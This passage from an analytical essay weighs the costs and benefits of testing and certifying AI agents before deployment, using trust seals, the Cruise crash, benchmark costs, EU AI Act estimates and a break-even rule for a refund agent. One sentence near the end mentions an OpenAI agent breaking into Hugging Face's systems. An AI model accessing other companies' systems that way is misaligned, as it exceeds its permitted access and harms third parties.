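Los Angeles also had advantages that the market for agents lacks. County employees inspected every restaurant at random times, restaurants could not choose their inspector, and all the grades had the same format. In cities where display was voluntary, hygiene improved almost as much as where it was compulsory, though Jin and Leslie warn that restaurants may have expected display to become compulsory later. Because every restaurant had been inspected, diners could reasonably suspect one with no card in the window, whereas a vendor without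 an AIUC-1 certificate may never have applied for one.

Online trust seals show how badly a voluntary certificate can fail. In the 2000s, websites could display a seal from TRUSTe to reassure visitors about privacy. The economist Benjamin Edelman compared sites with and without the seal, using results from a service that checked for problems such as harmful downloads and unwanted email. About 5.4% of the sealed sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. Edelman argued that this happened because TRUSTe checked applicants too lightly and dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable. A seal from the Better Business Bureau, which examined applicants more closely, did not have this problem.

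In the second row of the signalling table, both kinds of firm apply and the certificate carries no information. The trust-seal result is worse because careless sites applied more often than careful ones, so a visitor would have done slightly better to distrust the seal. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of its promised yearly rechecks. Visitors could not have known this from the seal, and a company buying an agent has the same problem with a certificate unless it reads the audit report.

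### Waymo and Cruise

People often cite self-driving taxis as an example of safety deciding whether a company succeeds. In 2023 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, and Cruise, owned mostly by General Motors, both ran driverless cars in San Francisco. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw them into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged them about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

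California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. A law firm that Cruise hired found that staff had tried to show regulators a video of the dragging, but that a poor internet connection interfered and nobody described what the video would have shown. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report about the crash and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. Less than two months earlier, Waymo had raised $5.6 billion to expand.

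The contrast fits the argument, but the companies differed in other ways. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, four years before Cruise was founded, and Alphabet could afford to wait longer for a profit than a carmaker with factories to convert to electric vehicles. General Motors said it left because of growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so it might have left even without the crash.

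Earlier in 2023, Cruise had published figures showing fewer collisions than human drivers over its first million driverless miles. Those figures did not save it in October, when regulators lost confidence that it would tell them about a bad event. The case is therefore better evidence about candour than about test results. A company that deploys an agent may protect its reputation more by giving a prompt and complete account of the agent's first serious failure than by earning a certificate beforehand.

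The punishment also came from a regulator that could take the cars off the road, so it did not depend on passengers noticing the difference in safety and switching companies. Nobody needs a permit to run a refund agent, so a retailer that hid a failure might lose nothing until a customer or journalist found out.

### When the advantage fades

A certificate stops being an advantage once every vendor has one. Suppose ten equally good vendors bid for a contract and the buyer considers only certified ones. If two are certified, each of those two has a one-in-two chance of winning. Once all ten are certified, each has a one-in-ten chance, the same as before anyone was certified, but each now pays 60,000 dollars to take part. Aguardic predicts that AIUC-1 will soon become "table stakes", something every vendor needs to compete. If that is right, vendors will need certification to avoid losing business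 but will no longer win any by having it. Buyers could still benefit if vendors had to improve their agents to pass.

The advantage can also disappear sooner. One serious failure by a certified agent could make buyers doubt every holder of the certificate, including those that deserved it. A law requiring audits would remove the distinction between vendors that volunteer for them and those that don't. Large buyers may learn to test agents on their own cases, as Epoch AI did with its own work, which would leave them little reason to pay extra for an outside assessment. If models improve enough that even careless vendors' agents rarely fail, buyers will pay less to avoid those agents.

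An advantage lasts longer if competitors cannot buy it from an auditor. After two years, the retailer would have thousands of graded conversations with real customers, a list of the ways its agent has failed, and staff who know which refund cases are difficult. When a better model came out, the retailer could test it on those cases and switch within days. A competitor could buy the same model and certificate that week, but it would still have to collect its own cases.

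## The argument from cost and delay

While the retailer was building its sandbox, a rival could have released an untested refund agent to customers and started collecting real cases of its own. Critics of testing before release think careful companies put themselves at this disadvantage too often. Testing costs money and takes up the time of experts in the job, who are scarce. Models change every few months, so results go out of date. Many of the costs are fixed, so they burden small firms more than large ones. Testing also delays the benefit to customers when the agent would have helped them.

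Most of the organised criticism concerns compulsory requirements. The German AI Association (2026), a trade body, argued in March that the way the EU was implementing its AI Act put disproportionate burdens on start-ups and smaller companies. The Center for Data Innovation (2021), a think tank, had already warned that the Act would be expensive and would deter investment in European AI start-ups. Governments have partly accepted the argument: the US shortened its planned review of new models, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules. The argument applies equally to tests that a company chooses to run, where the costs are easier to work out.

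### What a test run costs

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard runs different agents through the same benchmarks and publishes what they cost. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or just under $2 a run. Some of that money was wasted, because the team discovered a data leak only after paying for one customer-service agent's runs and had to throw out the results.

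Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, breaks the leaderboard's bills down by benchmark. Testing one agent on the whole selection costs roughly $800 in model fees at the median, but the range is wide:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Median cost of testing one agent | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline customer service | 50 | $22 | $180 |
| GAIA, general assistant | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
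| SWE-bench Verified, programming (a selection) | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web, tasks on websites | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |

The refund agent's work most resembles the first row, where the median is 44 cents a task. At that price, the 299 cases needed to support a claim of 99% reliability would cost about $130 in model fees, and the 2,995 needed for 99.9% would cost about $1,300. With the most expensive agent in that row, at $3.61 a task, the larger test would cost nearly $11,000.

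Human graders cost more. Suppose two experienced employees each spend ten minutes grading every one of the 299 conversations, and their time costs the retailer $50 an hour. Grading would take about 100 hours and cost about $5,000, nearly 40 times the model fees. An agent that reads hospital records needs clinicians to grade it, and their time is more expensive and harder to get.

Building the test also takes work. Kapoor and colleagues write that setting up a single benchmark could take a person a week, until they built a shared harness that cut the work to hours. An outside audit adds fees. The European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* put an audit of a company's quality management system at €1,000 to €2,000 a day, or €10,000 to €20,000 for ten days. The company's staff would also spend time on it.

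### Whether testing gets cheaper as AI does

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by Epoch AI in September 2026, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the refund agent's model fees would drop from $130 to $10 in a year, and the total bill, including the graders, would drop 2%, from about $5,130 to $5,010.

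Even the model fees may not fall, because companies tend to move to newer models. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests fell five- to tenfold a year, which agrees with an earlier rough estimate by Epoch AI. Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model on those tests rose three- to 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and wrote out much more reasoning before answering. The overall cost of running benchmarks stayed flat or rose. The researchers' price data end in November 2025, and they did not include the newer benchmarks for agents, which they describe as becoming prohibitively expensive.

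The retailer can avoid much of this by not buying the best model. If last year's model handles refunds well enough, the retailer gets the price cut and keeps its test results. Testing can also show whether a cheaper model is good enough. On one set of scientific tasks, Kapoor and colleagues found that o4-mini scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 30% at about five times the cost. They also found that making models reason for longer lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons. Tinkoff and colleagues report that about one in five respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. For those companies, a test costing a few hundred dollars could pay for itself by identifying a cheaper model that works, even if it found no dangerous failures.

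Using AI to do the graders' work would save more, but people still have to check the AI judge. The companies in Plumb's report have also become warier of relying on automated checks alone.

### When the model changes

A new leading model comes out every few months, but switching to it often takes weeks of extra engineering. In *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, Marshall (2026) reports an October VentureBeat survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the previous year, 47% of their companies had replaced the model in a live AI system while keeping the application around it. Of those, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% needed more than a month. Only 13% found the switch almost effortless.

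Retesting is among the concerns of the seven technology leaders interviewed for *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (Murphy, 2026). Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without notice and keep the same name, so some companies may need to retest without knowing it.

If the retailer tests for four weeks and replaces the model every 13, it spends nearly a third of each model's life waiting for results. The team can reuse the test cases, agreed outcomes, graders and dummy payment service when the model changes, so the delay is a weaker objection than it would be if every test had to start from nothing. The finding that the payment system rejects a refund of 200.01 dollars also still applies. For each new model, the team has to rerun the agent, check the new trajectories and replace any cases that engineers have used to repair the agent.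 If programs check the payments and two people read only 60 conversations, the checking takes 20 hours of their time.

Marshall's figures don't separate testing from other engineering, so they can't show how much of the delay comes from tests. A good set of test cases might even shorten a swap.

Ndzomga proposes running only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, because tasks that almost every agent passes or fails do little to show which agent is better. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and still ranked agents well. When the agents used unfamiliar harnesses, the best ways of choosing tasks put about 90% of pairs in the right order, but predictions of the agents' scores became much less accurate. The retailer could use the method to narrow ten models down to two, but not to show that the winner is 99% reliable, because the method removes the easy cases that make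 up most of the real work.

### What the EU expects compliance to cost

The most detailed official cost estimates are for the EU's AI Act, though they date from 2021, before the EU adopted the law and before today's agents existed. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) estimated that high-risk systems would make up 5% to 15% of AI applications and that other systems would face no compulsory costs. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, did the supporting research with two partners and later defended it in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021).

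| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements, per high-risk application | €6,000–7,000 once, and €5,000–8,000 in recurring costs |
| Verifying that the application complies | €3,000–7,500 |
| Setting up a quality management system from nothing | €193,000–330,000, then €71,400 a year |
| Total compliance cost by 2025, according to the Commission | €100–500 million |
| Total cost by 2025, according to the Center for Data Innovation | More than €30 billion |

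The figures in the last two rows differ at least 60-fold. CEPS had estimated that compliance could add 17% to the cost of an AI system, and the Center for Data Innovation apparently applied this to all AI spending in Europe. CEPS replied that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, about a tenth of the total, and in full only to companies that weren't already doing any of the required work, such as checking their systems' accuracy. CEPS is right, and the €30 billion figure is far too high.

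The critics have a better point about quality management systems, the documented procedures by which a company controls its work. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff left out the cost of these systems on the grounds that most companies making AI systems already had one. That may be true of medical device makers, but a start-up with ten employees may well have none. According to DataGuidance's summary, the supporting study put yearly compliance at about €30,000 for an average AI product, or 17% of the investment. That implies an investment of about €176,000, less than the lowest estimate for a new quality management system. For a small firm with one high-risk product, the official averages badly understate the cost.

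Critics also overstate the savings from cutting the rules. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) forecasts savings of up to €5 billion by 2029 from a whole package of digital measures, which also changes rules on data, privacy and cybersecurity. The German AI Association treats that figure as a measure of the burden of the AI rules. Eunews (2025) reports that lighter AI Act requirements for smaller companies are expected to save at least €225 million a year.

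### Why small firms pay more

The number of test cases depends on the claim being tested, so a shop with 20 refund requests a week needs the same 299 clean cases as the retailer with 50,000 a year. If the test costs about $5,000, the retailer pays ten cents per request in the first year and the shop pays about five dollars. If a person approves every refund instead, the shop needs a much smaller test. Matching the effort to the risk helps small firms most, because a fixed checklist would take up a larger share of their budget.

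Exempting small firms creates other problems. The European Commission argued in 2021 that a small software company can affect millions of people, and that small firms gain more from general trust in AI because they have no famous brand to rely on. An exemption also needs a size limit. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) describes how costs rise sharply when a company passes 249 employees and loses its special treatment, which may discourage it from hiring. The Commission's remedy is a further category for companies with up to 749 employees, which makes the increase at 250 employees smaller but moves part of it to 750.

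Large companies are already pulling ahead of smaller ones in their use of agents. Testing costs are probably not the main reason, because the gap Tinkoff and colleagues found emerged while almost no law required anyone to test an agent.

### What self-driving cars show about waiting

The best-known calculation of the harm from waiting is *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), which compared two policies for self-driving cars in the United States. One lets consumers use the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other waits until they are 75% or 90% safer. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how fast people would switch, how fast the cars would improve, how much people would drive and whether ordinary cars would also get safer. Waiting did not save lives in the long run in any scenario, and in some it led to more than half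 a million additional deaths.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) works through one pair of scenarios:

| | Release when slightly safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety compared with human drivers | 10% better at first, about 90% better by 2035 | Nearly perfect from the start |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
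| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release saves more lives because the cars learn from driving. A small test fleet covers few miles, so a car that has to become nearly perfect before it goes on sale improves slowly, while human drivers go on killing more than 37,000 people a year. But a public backlash after a crash could stop the whole industry, so Kalra thought the right time to start selling the cars was probably somewhere between when they beat the average driver and when they are nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse had co-founded a self-driving company and said that this had not influenced the work.

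The model also assumes that someone can tell when a car is 10% safer. Kalra and Paddock had shown earlier that test-driving could not establish this before release, and RAND acknowledges in its article that no accepted method for doing so existed.

The case for early release is generally weaker for business agents than for cars. The delay in RAND's example is 20 years, while the retailer's is four weeks, and nobody dies if staff keep handling refunds for another month. An agent that would spot dangerous drug combinations in a hospital with too few pharmacists is much more like RAND's example.

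Kalra and Groves found that waiting would lead to few or no extra deaths only if the cars could improve quickly without widespread use, which they thought implausible. A single deployer of agents comes close to meeting that condition. The retailer's model will improve at the same pace whether or not the retailer uses it, because the developer learns from its own research and its other customers. By waiting, the retailer misses the chance to learn how its own customers behave, but it can learn this through a limited release in stages.

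The study is most relevant to an organisation that refuses to use an agent until it makes no mistakes. If staff send 3% of refunds to the wrong account and the agent sends 1%, each month of waiting causes avoidable errors. The organisation has to know both rates, so it needs to do some testing before it can argue that testing should stop.

### A break-even rule for the refund agent

A simple rule puts the two sides of the argument together. Testing is worth its cost if

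p·d·L > C + B·w

where p is the chance that the agent has a serious defect, d is the chance that the tests find it, L is the loss if it reaches customers, C is the cost of the tests, B is what the agent would earn in a week, and w is the number of weeks that testing delays it. The left side is the loss that the tests can be expected to prevent.

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the refund agent has a 10% chance of a serious defect, and the tests would find it 60% of the time. The tests cost $40,000, including the sandbox and the red team, and each week of delay costs $15,000.

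| Loss from the defect | Delay | Expected loss prevented | Cost of tests and delay | Does testing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million dollars | 4 weeks | 120,000 | 100,000 | Yes |
| 1 million dollars | 4 weeks | 60,000 | 100,000 | No |
| 1 million dollars | 1 week | 60,000 | 55,000 | Yes |

In the first row, the delay costs more than the tests do, so a company that wants to test more cheaply should first try to shorten the delay. It can build the test environment while engineers are still building the agent, and run hundreds of cases in parallel.

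The rule compares one fixed test plan with no testing at all, but those are rarely the only options. Suppose the first week of testing costs 15,000 dollars and gives a 40% chance of finding the defect, and the next three weeks cost another 25,000 and raise that chance to 60%. With 2 million dollars at stake, the first week prevents an expected loss of 80,000 and costs 30,000, including delay. The other three weeks prevent a further 40,000 and cost 70,000. The full plan satisfies the rule, but the retailer would be 30,000 dollars better off stopping after the first week.

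Hard limits affect whether a delay is worthwhile more than better tests do. The retailer's payment system caps refunds at 5,000 dollars a day, so a fault that went unnoticed for 30 days would cost at most 150,000. Preventing that loss is worth 0.1 × 0.6 × 150,000, or 9,000 dollars, which doesn't justify even one week of delay. A loss of 2 million would have to come from something the cap doesn't cover, such as thousands of leaked addresses, so the retailer should spend its testing time on those risks.

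The least reliable estimate is p, the chance of a serious defect. In the first row, testing costs more than it can be expected to save if p is below about 8%, and few teams can tell a 5% chance from a 10% one before they have tested anything. A cheap first round of tests also helps with this estimate, since an agent that fails badly in its first 50 cases probably has more faults to find. When the two sides of the rule are close, the calculation can't show whether testing is worth the cost.

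### When other people bear the loss

The retailer will test too little if it counts only its own losses. Suppose a leak of addresses would do 2 million dollars of harm, half to the retailer and half to its customers. Testing would save the retailer an expected 60,000 dollars but cost it 100,000, so it releases the agent untested. The expected saving for the retailer and its customers together is 120,000 dollars, which makes testing worthwhile.

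Customers may also lose from the delay. If the agent would save them 5,000 dollars' worth of time a week, a four-week delay costs them 20,000 dollars, and the two sides are equal. The retailer's own calculation leads to too little testing only if testing would prevent more harm to other people than the delay causes them. That may or may not be true of a refund agent. But when an agent can break into other companies' systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the people at risk gain nothing from an earlier release.

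Small firms have another reason to skip tests. A start-up with assets of 200,000 dollars can't pay 2 million in damages. The most it can lose is 200,000, so by the same rule testing is worth only 12,000 dollars to it. The firms least able to afford testing may therefore have the least to gain from it, even when their agents could do as much harm as a large company's. Compulsory insurance would help, because the insurer would have to pay the full claim.

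### Whether moving first pays

Critics could object that the rule leaves out their main worry, which is losing the market to a rival. If that happened during those four weeks, the retailer would lose far more than the 60,000 dollars in delayed benefits.

The general evidence for a first-mover advantage is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. In *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), the marketing researchers Golder and Tellis traced the history of about 500 brands in 50 product categories. Earlier studies had found that pioneers kept large market shares, but those studies left out failed companies and relied on survivors' accounts of who came first. Golder and Tellis found that almost half of the pioneers failed, and that early market leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. The study covered mostly consumer products, and software markets may move faster, but a lead of a few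 weeks still looks unimportant compared with 13 years.

Some features of agents favour deploying early and others favour waiting. Swapping a model takes weeks of engineering, so business customers will probably be slow to replace an agent that already works, which favours whoever sold it to them first. But if the price of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year, a company that starts a year later pays about a thirteenth of what the first company paid for the same performance. An early start probably matters most to a vendor competing for long contracts. It matters less to a retailer, whose customers chose the shop for its goods and prices. Few of them will leave if the retailer delays its agent by a month and refunds keep taking two days in the meantime.

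The cost of waiting also depends on how much money agents make or save, and so far the returns from AI have been modest. In the McKinsey survey, 37% of respondents said AI had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. Over that year, the share of organisations scaling AI across the business rose from 38% to 44%. Only 6% of respondents both attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its impact significant. These answers cover all uses of AI and are the respondents' own estimates, so they don't show how likely a particular agent is to be profitable. Respondents most often reported lower costs from AI in supply chains, service operations and manufacturing. A refund agent is part of service operations.

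The 6% who gained most from AI were more than three times as likely as others to be scaling agents in most business functions. They were also much more likely to be working to prevent unauthorised or unintended actions by AI. The survey can't show that caution raised their profits, because there were only 92 of them and companies that use more agents have more to guard against. But it gives no sign that they profited by skipping precautions.
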